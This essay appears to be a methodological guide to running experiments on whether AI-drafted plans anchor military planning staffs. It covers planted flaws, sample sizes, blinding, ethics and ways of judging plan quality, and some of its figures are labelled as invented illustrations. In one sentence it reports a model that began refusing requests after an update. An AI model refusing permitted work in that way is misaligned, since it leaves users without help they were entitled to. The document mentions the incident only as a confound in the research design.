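The records can show this kind of unequal treatment. NATO doctrine calls for judging every course of action by the same criteria, with the same weights. The coder can check whether the staff did that and whether it played each option against the same enemy responses. The coder can also note whether the staff repaired or dropped an option each time someone found a weakness in it.

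A staff that repairs four of the five weaknesses it finds in the draft, but drops each of its two alternatives at the first weakness, appears to favour the draft. This might also be good judgement, if the weaknesses in the alternatives were worse.

Varying an arbitrary feature of the draft can show whether staffs drop an option because of its flaws or because the draft didn't choose it. Half the staffs get a draft that crosses at the northern ford and half get one that crosses at the southern ford, and the commander orders all of them to examine both. The northern approach is mined. In invented results, 8 of 10 staffs whose draft chose the northern ford keep it under consideration by sending engineers to clear the mines. Only 3 of 10 do so when the northern ford is the alternative, and the rest drop it. The ford and the mines are the same in both groups, so the 50-point gap comes from which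 draft the staff received.

Effort may explain some of that gap. Adding engineers to a finished plan takes minutes, while a staff that has only sketched the northern crossing must first work out the rest of that plan.

### When one option is enough

Experienced planners might object that good staffs often consider only one option, and are right to do so. Fallesen's review gives them a lot of support. It describes recognition-primed decision making, in which an experienced person quickly thinks of one option, checks it against a minimum standard, and builds on it if it falls short. Fallesen found that planning this way could be faster with no apparent loss of effectiveness. Deciding earlier than doctrine prescribed, and judging options one at a time, produced results at least as good as the official method. He recommended dropping the guidance to avoid early decisions.

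Research on chess supports the same conclusion. *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information* describes an experiment by Charness and colleagues in which experts looked more at the pieces that mattered for the best move than intermediate players did. The difference appeared within the first five places their eyes rested. Someone who sees the important things that fast may not need three options. The U.S. Army's *Developing multiple sustainment courses of action in support of a maneuver plan* acknowledges that there is sometimes time for only one.

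The objection is a good reason not to treat a higher count as better planning, but it is much weaker against using the count to compare staffs with and without a draft. If experienced staffs develop 1.2 genuine options on average without a draft and 1.1 with one, the draft has hardly narrowed the range they consider. A fall from 2.5 to 1.1 would show that these staffs normally develop more options and stopped doing so when they were given a draft, but it would not show whether their plans were worse as a result.

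The case for considering only one option also depends on where that option comes from. A veteran's first idea draws on years of experience with similar situations, and the veteran usually has some sense of why it fits. An AI draft doesn't come from that experience. An experienced officer might recognise a good draft as quickly as he would have thought of the plan himself, while a less experienced one could accept it because it reads well. The count of options considered would be one in both cases.

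When a staff considers only one option, what the officers did with it can help show whether they examined it or merely accepted it. Fallesen also found that better planners try to find out how their plans could go wrong. The coder can therefore record how many enemy responses the officers tried against the option, which weaknesses they found and what they changed. A staff that took the draft's northern attack, tested it against a counterattack and moved its reserve as a result has done some real planning. If the recordings contain only a discussion of the slide's layout, the experimenter has reason to worry, even if the officers are experienced.

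## How many staffs are needed, and how to run the study

Each staff counts as one result, so a study with 20 staffs of eight officers has 20 results, not 160. Questioning the officers separately wouldn't change this, because the members of a staff have argued with one another for days and would mostly report the same decision. Staffs are scarce, so the experimenter has to learn as much as possible from each one.

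### What ten per arm can show

An experiment with ten participants per arm can establish little, as the flight-planning study shows. Smith and colleagues write in their summary that one version of the tool caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor route. This compares 4 of 10 pilots in the automatic group with 1 of 10 in the sketch-only group, and they report no significance test for the difference. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a two-sided p of about 0.30, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −8 to +60 percentage points, a range that includes both no effect and a very large one.

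The suggestion may still have had a real effect that the experiment was too small to confirm. If the true rates were 40% and 10%, an experiment with ten pilots per arm would reach p < 0.05 only about 15% of the time. This chance of detecting a real effect is the study's power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The standard formula then gives:

n per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.4 − 0.1)² ≈ 29

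The 1.96 comes from the 0.05 threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A study needs about 30 staffs per arm, or nearer 38 if it uses Fisher's exact test, which is conservative with small samples. The invented result for the weak bridge had the same two rates with 20 staffs per arm, and its p-value was 0.06.

Choosing a sample size from the pilots' results would be risky, because the true difference could be much smaller than 30 points, and detecting a difference between 20% and 10% takes about 200 staffs per arm. The experimenter should instead plan for the difference that would matter to a commander. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also recommends a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, which raises the 30 per arm to about 50, or 100 staffs in total, more than any staff college is likely to have available.

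### Several items in each draft

One draft can contain several planted flaws or arbitrary features, and each gives a separate result. But results from the same staff tend to be alike, because a staff that trusts the draft will keep more of everything in it. Statisticians describe this likeness with the intraclass correlation, ρ. If ρ is 0, knowing that a staff kept one item says nothing about the others. If ρ is 1, each staff keeps all of them or none. With m items per draft, the number of independent results that the study is really worth is:

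staffs × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The effective sample size is the total number of items divided by the design effect. For 12 staffs with 10 items each and a ρ of 0.2, that is 120 / 2.8, or about 43, which is far more than the number of staffs but far less than the number of items.

Each added item helps less than the one before. One staff's results can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent results, which is 5 when ρ is 0.2. With that ρ, ten items per staff are worth 3.6 independent results, and a hundred are worth only 4.8. Adding staffs has no such limit. If 24 staffs have five items each, the study still collects 120 results, but they are worth 67 independent ones.

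The next table shows how many staffs per arm a study needs to detect 40% against 10%, starting from 30 independent results per arm.

| Items per draft | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 9 | 12 | 19 |
| 10 | 5 | 9 | 17 |
| 20 | 3 | 8 | 16 |

The smallest numbers are too optimistic, because a few staffs give only a rough estimate of how much staffs vary. Adding one or two staffs per arm is sensible. A draft should hold only three or four planted flaws, so the four-item row is the realistic one for flaws. Arbitrary features are less conspicuous, so a draft can hold ten.

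Nobody has published a value of ρ for military staffs. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.10 for teaching programmes and clinical sites, and *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values between 0 and 0.20. Those figures describe how alike people in the same group are. Decisions within a single plan could well be more alike, so it would be prudent to check that the study still works with a ρ of 0.5.

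Using several cases per person strengthens the evidence from the thirty pilots. Over all four cases, the final choice matched the computer's suggestion 30 times out of 40 in the automatic group and 14 times out of 40 in the sketch-only group. If ρ was 0.2, each set of 40 choices is equivalent to 25 independent choices, and the difference of 40 points has a p below 0.01. This is decent evidence that the suggestions affected the pilots' choices. But the difference measures the whole draft effect, including cases where the suggestion was sound, and the evidence about the poor route in Case 3 is as weak as before.

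Arbitrary features have a further advantage if the experimenter draws each one separately at random for every staff. If the drafts had no influence, each feature of a plan would have a 50% chance of matching the draft, independently of the other features, however similar the staff's own decisions were. So ρ doesn't weaken the test of whether there is any influence. With 12 staffs and 10 features, chance alone would give about 60 matches out of 120, and a result at least as far from 60 as 72 would occur only about 4% of the time. But ρ does make estimates of the size of the influence less precise, because staffs differ in how readily they follow a draft. If 72 of the 120 features match (60%), the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way with a ρ of 0.2, compared with 9 if ρ were zero.

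### Analysing a small number of staffs

The safest analysis reduces each staff to one number, such as the share of planted flaws that appear in its final plan, and compares the averages of the two arms. A multilevel model uses more of the data by analysing every item separately, while allowing staffs to differ in how readily they keep the draft's content and items to differ in difficulty. This helps when the items differ a lot, but the usual versions of these models assume many groups.

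Kahan, Forbes and colleagues (2016), in *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials*, simulated medical trials of a treatment that did nothing. With six groups of patients, ordinary multilevel models found a significant effect in more than 8% of trials instead of the expected 5%, and another common method did so in 18.5%. Small-sample corrections fixed the problem, as did reducing each group to one number. They then reanalysed a real trial of blood transfusion with 936 patients in six groups. Every analysis estimated the same effect, but the one that ignored the groups gave a p-value below 0.001, while the three sound methods gave p-values between 0.04 and 0.15.

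A randomisation test avoids most of these assumptions. Suppose the experimenter randomly divides 12 staffs into two arms of six, which can be done in 924 ways. After the exercise, the experimenter calculates the difference between the arms, then recalculates it as if the staffs had been divided in each of the other 923 ways. If 20 of the 924 divisions give a difference at least as large as the real one, p is 20/924, or about 0.02. According to *Permutation‐based multiple testing corrections for P‐values and confidence intervals*, such tests are exact at any sample size, whereas standard methods are probably biased with seven groups per arm.

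A study can also be too small for this test to be useful. With six staffs, there are only 20 ways to choose which three get the draft, and two of those always tie for the most extreme result. So p can't fall below 0.10, even if every staff with the draft keeps all its flaws and no other staff makes the same mistakes.

With so few staffs, an unlucky draw could put most of the experienced officers in one arm. The experimenter can list every way of dividing the staffs between the arms, discard those that leave the arms unequal in experience, and choose one of the rest at random. In simulations, *Analysis methods for covariate-constrained cluster randomized trials with time-to-event outcomes* found that this raised power, and more so with eight groups per arm than with 13. The randomisation test has to use the same shortened list.

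Pairing two scenarios can save more staffs. If each staff plans one scenario with a draft and another without, the study needs (1 − r)/2 times as many staffs as a two-arm trial, where r is the correlation between a staff's two scores. With an r of 0.5, that means 16 staffs instead of 64. The saving may be smaller in practice, because how readily a staff follows drafts affects only its score with a draft, so the two scores may be only weakly correlated. Pairing also risks carry-over from the first scenario to the second. To avoid that risk, the experimenter can instead give every staff a short planning problem without AI before assigning the arms of a two-arm trial. Adjusting for each staff's score on that problem cuts the number of staffs needed by r², or 25% if r is again 0.5.

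A second scenario is also valuable because a study with one river crossing measures the effect of a draft only on that crossing, however many staffs take part. Across the pilots' four cases, the difference between the automatic and sketch-only groups ranged from 20 to 70 points.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes running volunteers through a trial protocol and concludes that studies of how much AI helps people should aim for rich description instead of statistical power. This is good advice for a college with six staffs, and the pilots' think-aloud records were more informative than their result of 4 against 1. But description can't establish how often staffs would have made the same choice without the draft. A small study can report what happened in detail, give the confidence interval, and leave the general claim to a larger study.

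### Before the exercise

The experimenter should name one primary measure before seeing any results. With four kinds of measure, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one gives a false positive is up to 19%. For planted flaws, the obvious choice is the average excess survival across all of them. The other measures are still worth reporting if they are labeled secondary.

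Preregistration means filing a date-stamped copy of the measure, the analysis and the rules for excluding staffs before the exercise starts. Researchers who can't use a public registry for a military study could leave a sealed copy with their ethics board. Writing the main result in advance, with a blank for the number, helps the team check that it agrees on what it is measuring. The sentence might read, "Among 18 staffs of majors planning a river crossing over three days, receiving the AI draft raised the share of planted flaws in the final plan by __ percentage points, compared with having the same documents and no draft."

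The next step is a pilot with two or three staffs that won't take part in the main study. It should show whether the mission fits the time, whether the flaws are too easy or too hard to spot, whether the recorders work in a noisy room and whether two coders can agree. The CADET team took its human plans from past Army exercises instead of assembling new staffs. A college could likewise use archived plans for the same scenario to see which ford staffs usually choose. Those plans can't replace the no-draft arm, because the officers who wrote them had different documents and deadlines.

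After the pilot, the experimenter freezes the draft and records the model's exact version, the date, the settings, the full prompt and every change made by hand. If staffs can also ask a model questions during the exercise, its version has to stay fixed too. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run experiments on how AI affects people's performance. One described a model that began refusing requests after an update, so participants before and after the update were not using the same tool.

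### During the exercise

Staffs in the no-draft arm may get a draft anyway. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, warns that search engines now include AI answers and that participants can use AI tools after hours. Officers in a three-day exercise can do the same on their phones in the evening. Suppose the flaw appears in 40% of plans written with the draft and 10% of plans written without it. If a third of the no-draft staffs secretly obtain a similar draft with the same flaw, the second figure rises to 20%, and the measured effect falls from 30 percentage points to 20.

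Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites, monitoring, and an amnesty at the end, when participants can admit to using AI without penalty. Some would then exclude those who admitted it. For the main analysis, it is better to keep their staffs in the assigned arm, as with staffs that never open their draft, and to use the admissions to judge how far contamination has shrunk the effect.

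Banning AI can also cause problems. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment that let programmers use AI on only some tasks. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Officers told to plan a river crossing can't withhold the task, but they can put less effort into it. If staffs normally have a chatbot, a more realistic comparison would let both arms use the same one and give the finished draft to only one arm. The study would then measure the effect of receiving a finished draft, rather than the effect of AI in general.

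The time the draft arm spends reading the draft should count towards the deadline both arms share. Both arms should also have the same documents and software.

Every version of each plan should be saved automatically, with the staff's code and the time on the file. Otherwise, drafts may be lost. The version of Axon's police-report program that EFF investigated in 2025 kept none, and an Axon product manager had said this was deliberate, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for customers.

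The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, could identify more than 3,000 reports that its officers had written with the program in about four months. That is far more material than any staff college will produce, but without the drafts, nobody can tell whether an error came from the program or the officer, or whether the officer changed anything at all. Nobody can compare different drafts generated from the same recording either. The office could find its reports because they carried a searchable disclosure, while the police in Lafayette, Indiana, couldn't list which of theirs had involved the program. A staff study should therefore also label each file with the draft its staff received, in a field that the coders can't see.

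### Before coding

Coders can still recognise the arms after the plans are retyped into one template, so the experimenter also has to remove smaller clues such as the file's author and creation time, remarks like "as in the AI product", and names copied from the draft. If the draft named its phase lines after cities, a plan with a phase line called Boston probably came from the draft arm. Numbering the lines instead removes the clue without changing the operation.

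CADET's experimenters had to hide an even more obvious clue, because the human staffs had written their schedules by hand. According to *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*, the experimenters typed these schedules into a spreadsheet to make them look more like the computer's. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) reports that they also assigned the plans to judges at random. Retyping can introduce mistakes, so a second person should compare each retyped plan with the original.

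The experimenter can test the disguise by asking coders to guess each plan's arm after they have finished. Guessing 28 of 40 correctly is better than chance, but it doesn't prove that the disguise failed, because coders may have noticed the same northern attack in plan after plan. Asking them why they guessed as they did usually helps to distinguish these explanations. The person who runs the statistics should also know the arms only as X and Y until the main analysis is complete.

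### Threats that a larger study won't remove

Officers who suspect a test may read the draft more carefully than they would at work, or they may trust it more because they assume a college wouldn't hand out a bad plan. These reactions bias the result in opposite directions, and adding staffs won't separate them. The experimenter can truthfully describe the exercise as a study of how staffs plan, without mentioning drafts, and ask the officers at the end what they thought it was about. If the draft's effect is similar among staffs that guessed the purpose and staffs that didn't, suspicion probably matters little.

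Students are easier to recruit than working staffs, but they may respond differently. Kahn and colleagues compared their West Point cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets changed their answers after receiving advice in 14% of trials, compared with 23% for the public. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference. But the cadets also did better in the practice rounds (77% correct, against 52%), so they may have needed less advice. By the same reasoning, experienced planners might follow a draft less than students do. But if they have seen many good drafts, they may check the next one less. Members of student staffs have also often only just met, and a draft may appeal more to officers who haven't yet worked out how to divide the work.

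A bad exercise plan gets nobody killed, so officers may accept a draft that they would scrutinize if their own battalion had to carry it out. Rewarding writers for originality made them keep less of an AI's text, so the stakes probably matter for staffs too. Having each staff defend its plan in a wargame against a live opponent raises the stakes somewhat, provided that staffs in every arm of the study expect it.

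Results also go out of date. In early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a second experiment, which began that August, returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more, and METR considers the new data unreliable because so many people avoided working without AI. A study of drafts from a 2026 model could become outdated just as fast. Planted flaws should stay useful longer than natural ones, since the experimenter can put the same weak bridge into a newer model's draft. But officers' trust in AI will also change, and measuring that requires new staffs. If the college keeps the scenario secret, it can repeat the exercise each year with a current draft and see how the effect changes.

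### Ethical limits

An experimenter must never plant a flaw in a plan that anyone might carry out. This rules out contingency plans as well as plans for current operations, because a contingency plan can go unused for years and then be needed urgently. The scenario should use invented units and an invented place, every page should be marked as exercise material, and the experimenter should collect all copies of the flawed draft at the end.

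Planting flaws or putting a major's name on a machine's text deceives the participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* requires ethics board approval, informed consent and a debriefing for such deception. Consent is difficult in an organisation where people follow orders. One solution is for the college to run the exercise as a normal part of the course, and for someone outside the chain of command to ask each officer for permission to use the recordings and plans in research. Officers who refuse should not be penalised.

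In the debriefing, the experimenter should tell each staff what the flaws were, which ones it caught, which features were chosen at random and who really wrote the draft. This is the most useful part of the exercise for the officers, because they see what they missed. It also spoils the scenario for anyone they talk to, which is another reason to run all the staffs on the same days. If that is impossible, later groups need different flaws.

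The results must not affect anyone's grades, reports or promotion. The recordings will show which captain accepted the weak bridge, and a superior may want to know. Officers who expect their superiors to find out will check every line of the draft to protect themselves, and the study will no longer measure how they normally work. The college's commander should agree in writing, before the exercise, that only the research team will see results for individual staffs. The team should destroy the list linking names to codes after the analysis.

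## Judging whether following the draft was a mistake

Suppose a well-run study finds that staffs with the AI draft wrote plans much closer to it than staffs without it did. They may have followed the draft because it was good and they recognised this. Similarity scores can't rule this out, because they measure the draft's whole effect, justified or not. Planted flaws that survive into the final plan are harder to explain away, but even two such mistakes may be worth accepting if the draft also led to a better scheme of manoeuvre and let the staff finish a day early.

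The college can test part of this reply with the measures it already has. Testing the rest requires judging which plans were better, and since there is no right answer to compare them with, the college needs substitutes for one.

### Reading the measures together

In this table, "high" and "many" mean clearly above what staffs would produce without the draft's influence, and "low" and "few" mean close to that level.

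| Similar wording | Similar decisions | Planted flaws kept | Arbitrary choices followed | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | High | Few | Few | Selective use: staffs kept the parts that held up |
| Either | High | Few | Many | Staffs looked for mistakes and let the draft settle ties |
| High | High | Many | Many | Anchoring, perhaps because nobody read the draft closely |
| Low | High | Many | Either | Staffs reworded the draft without checking it |
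| Low | Low | Many | Few | Staffs designed their own operation on the draft's bad assumptions |
| Low | Low | Few | Few | Staffs set the draft aside |

The first row supports the officer's reply. If staffs removed the weak bridge, chose their own ford and still kept most of the draft, they probably kept it because it was sound. But the same pattern would appear if the planted flaws were too easy to find, so this conclusion depends on how well the pilot test measured their difficulty. The second row is ambiguous because a staff may reasonably treat the draft's choice as a hint about which ford is better.

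These explanations apply only to groups of staffs. If each of three flaws has a 40% chance of surviving, a staff will still remove all three about 22% of the time and look more careful than it was. Plotting each staff's surviving flaws against its similarity score would show any split between staffs that copied the draft and staffs that discarded it, which the averages would hide.

### Blind expert ratings

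When there is no right answer to compare the plans with, experimenters usually rely on the opinion of experts who don't know which staffs had the draft. The experimenter retypes the plans into one template and gives each judge a few from both arms, in random order. The judges must not have seen the draft, because someone who has read it may treat its northern attack as the standard solution and mark down plans that differ.

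Judges can also become anchored on a draft they have never seen. If eight of the first ten plans use the northern ford because their authors had the same draft, a judge may start to see that ford as the normal choice. Giving each judge only three or four plans limits this problem but requires more judges.

Experienced planners disagree even about narrow questions. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) had language models write mission analysis briefs for ten invented crises and graded them against 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements. To check the grading, four planners with formal training in joint operations each answered 19 pass-or-fail questions about each of ten briefs. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by a multi-rater kappa, was 0.42, and they split two against two on 26 of the 190 questions. Ratings of whole plans leave more room for opinion, so planners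 could easily agree less on those.

Averaging several judges helps. If r is the correlation between two judges' ratings, the standard formula for the reliability of the average of k judges is:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the correlation between two judges' ratings is 0.4, the average of three judges' ratings has a reliability of 0.67, and the average of six has a reliability of 0.80. But averaging only reduces errors that differ from judge to judge. If all six judges favour polished prose, averaging their ratings won't reduce that bias.

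That bias has been found outside the military. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), readers who preferred one of two texts praised it for citing relevant studies, which an AI had made up. The choice of judges can also reverse the result. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared human and AI literary writing. When the AI worked from prompts alone, readers with graduate training in writing strongly preferred the human passages, while other college-educated readers judged the AI's to be better written. The trained readers also agreed with one another far more (a kappa of 0.41, against 0.08). The judges of a plan should therefore be people who have carried out plans.

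### Checklists instead of impressions

Another way to reduce the influence of style is to have judges answer specific questions. In one MA-Bench crisis, the planning documents named seven partner governments in a table. A model's brief cited the table three times but referred to the governments only as "willing regional partners". A reader could easily pass over that phrase, but someone with a checklist item about the partners would notice that the names were missing. About 60% of the models' failures to meet requirements were outright omissions like this one, so judges who look only for wrong statements will miss most of the problems.

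Biggs and Anderson (2025), in *Using Tactical Decision Games as a Cognitive Assessment and Development Tool*, point out that ticking off the components of an order mainly shows whether it is complete, and the quality of its decisions is secondary. This could bias checklist scores, because every staff that copied a thorough AI draft could score highly even if its decisions were poor. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that a higher score means a better mission analysis. To show this, experts would need to judge whole briefs against the planning documents.

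A college should measure how well judges agree on both what a plan should include and what it should avoid before relying on either kind of question. Biggs and Anderson note that experts may agree more readily on what not to do than on the best action. The four planners, however, agreed less about harmful mistakes than about required content, although, judging from their notes, this may be partly because the questions were confusingly worded.

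A language model can apply a long checklist cheaply. The model that graded the MA-Bench briefs agreed with the planners about as well as the planners agreed with each other. MA-Bench also compared three AI judges from different companies. None favoured models from its own company by more than 0.03 on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1. But an AI had written every brief, so these results don't show whether AI judges favour AI-drafted plans over human ones. A staff study would have to test that separately.

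### A blind test of AI-assisted police reports

Adams et al. ran a blind comparison of this kind in policing. They had 92 supervisors rate 80 police reports from a randomised trial, without telling them which ones officers had written with AI. The supervisors averaged 21.8 years' experience of approving reports and produced 354 ratings, or between four and five per report. According to the ACLU, which opposes AI report-writing tools, officers had used Axon's Draft One for 20 of the 80 reports.

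The AI-assisted reports had longer words and were harder to read. The experienced supervisors rated them no better overall and lower on accuracy (p = 0.038). Adams describes the difference as a drop from about the 50th to the 36th percentile of perceived accuracy.

The accuracy result is only suggestive, because accuracy was one of six dimensions and a strict correction for six tests would require a p-value below about 0.008. All six estimates were negative. If the dimensions were independent, all six would have the same sign by chance about 3% of the time. They probably aren't independent, because a supervisor who dislikes a report will tend to mark it down on several of them. The accuracy ratings also measure how accurate the reports seemed to supervisors, which can differ from how accurate they were.

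The supervisors approved about 22% of reports in both groups, so counting approvals would have shown no difference. In a staff study, a commander's approval of a plan could be an equally insensitive measure. The supervisors also guessed which reports involved AI no better than chance, so the blinding worked.

Blinding matters because people who know about a tool may see benefits that blind judges don't. In *Writing at the speed of hype*, Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025) surveyed officers and supervisors after a randomised trial in one police agency. The supervisors, who presumably knew about the tool, said reports were noticeably better and more complete. Of the officers who had used it, 48% said it saved them time. But Adams says in RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026) that the time records showed no saving.

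### Doctors who had examined the same patients

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, went further by giving the judges first-hand knowledge of each case. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 health workers examined patients and wrote care plans. A language model then commented on each plan, and the worker could revise it. A physician separately examined the same patient, wrote a plan and provided the treatment, and only then compared the worker's two plans, which were labelled A and B at random.

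The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the AI had helped them give better care in 95% of cases. The physicians saw little improvement. They found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the AI's comments lowered that rate by about one percentage point, which could be chance. They judged the original and revised plans equally harmful for 51% of patients, and were almost evenly split on which plan was more harmful for the rest.

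Three academic doctors then judged the plans for 59 of these patients from the written records. The share of plans in which they found errors was 16 percentage points lower for the revised plans, and they judged the revised plan the less harmful of the two much more often than the original. The treating physicians saw no clear difference for the same patients. The researchers had picked these patients because the physicians' ratings were either very bad or very different between the two plans, so the size of the gap may not apply to other patients. Abaluck and colleagues can't say who was right. The academics had more training and may have seen future risks that the physicians underrated, especially from high blood pressure. The physicians had met the patients and may have known which advice would be of no use.

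A college can copy this procedure by having each judge plan the mission alone before reading anyone else's plan. A judge who has already worked out how long the crossing takes is less easily impressed by a neat timetable. But such judges may mark plans by their similarity to the judges' own. The Nigerian physicians' form encouraged this, since they had to say what harm would follow from using the worker's plan instead of their own. Using several judges who chose different operations would reduce the bias.

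The clinic study had no group of workers who revised their plans without AI comments, so workers might have made some of the changes anyway. The study still shows how poorly people can filter advice. About 53% of the AI's recommendations would have brought a worker's plan closer to the physician's. Among the recommendations workers followed, the figure was 58%, only slightly better than if they had chosen at random.

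### Comparing plans in pairs

A judge may find it easier to choose between two plans than to score each out of ten. The experimenter pairs a plan from a staff that had the draft with one from a staff that didn't, for the same mission, and asks which the judge would rather execute. If the draft made no difference to quality, plans from staffs that had it should win about half the time, excluding ties. This method removes the effect of some judges being stricter than others, but it shows only which plan is better, and both could be bad.

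The order of presentation can distort the result. The Nigerian physicians were about seven percentage points less likely to judge a plan the less harmful one if they saw it first. In the first weeks of the study, a software error always showed them the unassisted plan first, which would have biased the ratings in the AI's favour. The researchers dropped those ratings and kept the 491 visits with a random order. A staff study should also randomise the order, and show some pairs to a second judge in reverse order.

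Seeing the plans side by side can also weaken the blinding. Physicians who had read both plans did somewhat better than chance at guessing which was AI-assisted, and they tended to rate a plan more favourably if they believed it was the AI-assisted one. Adjusting for their guesses barely changed the results, but experimenters can only check this if they record the guesses.

### Playing the plans against a live opponent

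A wargame tests how a plan stands up to someone trying to defeat it. The experimenter gives each plan to a fresh team, which plays it against opponents who don't know where it came from. Umpires record whether the force captured its objective, how long that took and what it lost. The staff that wrote the plan shouldn't play it, because clever officers can rescue a poor plan by improvising.

One game says very little about a plan. Suppose luck and the skill of the players make results vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, while the plans themselves differ with a standard deviation of 5. The reliability of a plan's average score over k games is then:

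25 / (25 + 100 / k)

That gives 0.2 for one game, 0.5 for four and 0.8 for sixteen. Playing 24 plans sixteen times each takes 384 games, far more than a college could run by hand. Comparing only the averages of the two arms needs fewer games, but more repeats would not correct for an umpire who thinks northern attacks usually work.

How well a plan does also depends on the opponent. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play a US-China crisis in 48 teams. They designed the game to have no best action and randomly assigned each team a scripted China that either escalated or kept to the status quo. China's posture affected what the teams did. A college should therefore test each plan against several opponents, because a plan that beats one officer may not beat others.

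Language models could play hundreds of games overnight, but they may not play like people. When Lamparth and colleagues had models simulate the human teams, GPT-4o matched the humans' frequency on only 9 of 21 possible actions. Telling the models that their players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Newer models may do better, but a college should still compare an AI opponent with human ones on a few plans before using it for the rest.

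### Checking hard constraints

The most reliable substitute, though also the narrowest, is to check whether the plan is feasible. An engineer or a program can check whether the fuel lasts, whether the bridge holds and whether two battalions need the same road at the same hour. The answer doesn't depend on who wrote the plan or how well it is written. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that present test methods can't support broad claims about how a whole agentic system behaves, but that maturing methods could support limited ones, such as that an agent stays within constraints a computer can enforce.

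Passing every check shows only that a plan is possible. The checks also favour whichever planner is best at arithmetic, which in DASH-3 was probably the software.

Even when the facts are firm, there can still be a trade-off to judge. In the clinic study, laboratory tests showed which patients had malaria, a urinary infection or anaemia. The AI's comments led workers to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, and one of each was positive. The urinary infection tests cost about 50 cents each, so the extra ones may have been worthwhile, depending on the value of a patient's time and of finding one more case. Likewise, an engineer can calculate that a safer route takes two hours longer, but the commander has to decide whether the added safety is worth the delay.

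### The case for relying on a better planner

If these substitutes all indicate that the draft was better than what most staffs write alone, following it looks sensible, even for a staff that can't say why each part is right. People rely on maps and engineers' load tables in the same way, and a staff that checks everything has less time for the decisions that only it can make.

A calculation supports this view. Suppose a staff must choose between two options, and it is possible to know which is right. The tool chooses correctly 80% of the time and the staff 60%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the tool is right in 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of all cases and the staff in 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%. The tool is therefore right in about 73% of disagreements, and a staff with no further evidence should follow it. If officers filter advice as poorly as the Nigerian health workers did, their corrections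 may add little.

But the 80% figure has to be based on evidence. Richard and colleagues point out that operators can calibrate their reliance on a system only against a defined performance baseline, and that an agent which retains information between sessions may not be the same system from one week to the next. A tool's record on planning air strikes in Nevada is also weak evidence of how well it would plan a river crossing in Europe. A staff that trusts the tool because its prose is confident has no such baseline, even if the tool is excellent.

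### The case for independent judgement

The same calculation also shows why a staff should think for itself first. When the tool and the staff agree, the tool is right 86% of the time. The disagreements make up 44% of cases but contain 60% of the tool's mistakes, so they tell the commander where extra checking would do most good. If the staff simply copies the tool, they always agree, and this warning disappears. The staff's own plan was useful even if the commander would have followed the tool every time. (The benefit shrinks if both make the same mistakes, for example because they rely on the same faulty intelligence.)

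A second argument is that staff officers learn by planning. In the RTI International podcast, Adams calls writing "the act of thinking" and expects police officers to remember less of a report when they only review it. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, adds that writing forces investigators to take stock of what they know and how they know it. A military staff has similar reasons to work out its own plan, because it will have to change the plan when the enemy does something unexpected.

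These are informed opinions about police work, but a college could test them on staffs. After collecting the final plans, the experimenter announces that the enemy has destroyed the main bridge and gives every staff an hour to adapt without AI. Biggs and Anderson call this kind of question cognitive probing. If staffs that started from the draft adapt as well as the others, there is less reason to worry about lost understanding. If their plans scored higher but they adapt worse, the higher score came with a drawback that could not be seen by rating the written plan.

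### What higher average quality can hide

If plans based on the draft contain fewer serious errors, lose fewer soldiers in wargames and take half the time to produce, it would be unreasonable to call the staffs' reliance on it a failure just because their plans look alike. But average quality doesn't capture the combined effect of similar plans, which can matter because armies often use many plans at once.

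Suppose five brigades plan separate attacks. Working alone, each has a 30% chance of making an error serious enough to make its attack fail, independent of the others' errors. With drafts from one tool, there is a 10% chance that all five drafts contain the same serious error and every brigade keeps it; otherwise, none of the plans has a serious error. The average error rate falls from 30% to 10%, but the chance that all five attacks fail rises from 0.24% (0.3⁵) to 10%, about a fortyfold increase.

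Whether this is a bad trade depends on the campaign. If every attack has to succeed, the shared draft is far better, because five brigades working alone would have an 83% chance of at least one serious error. The shared draft is much worse if one success out of five is enough. Using tools from several companies might spread the risk, but perhaps not by much. Omissions, incomplete answers and outright errors made up similar shares of the failures across the twenty models in MA-Bench. That doesn't prove the models missed the same items, but it is a reason to check before treating their errors as independent.

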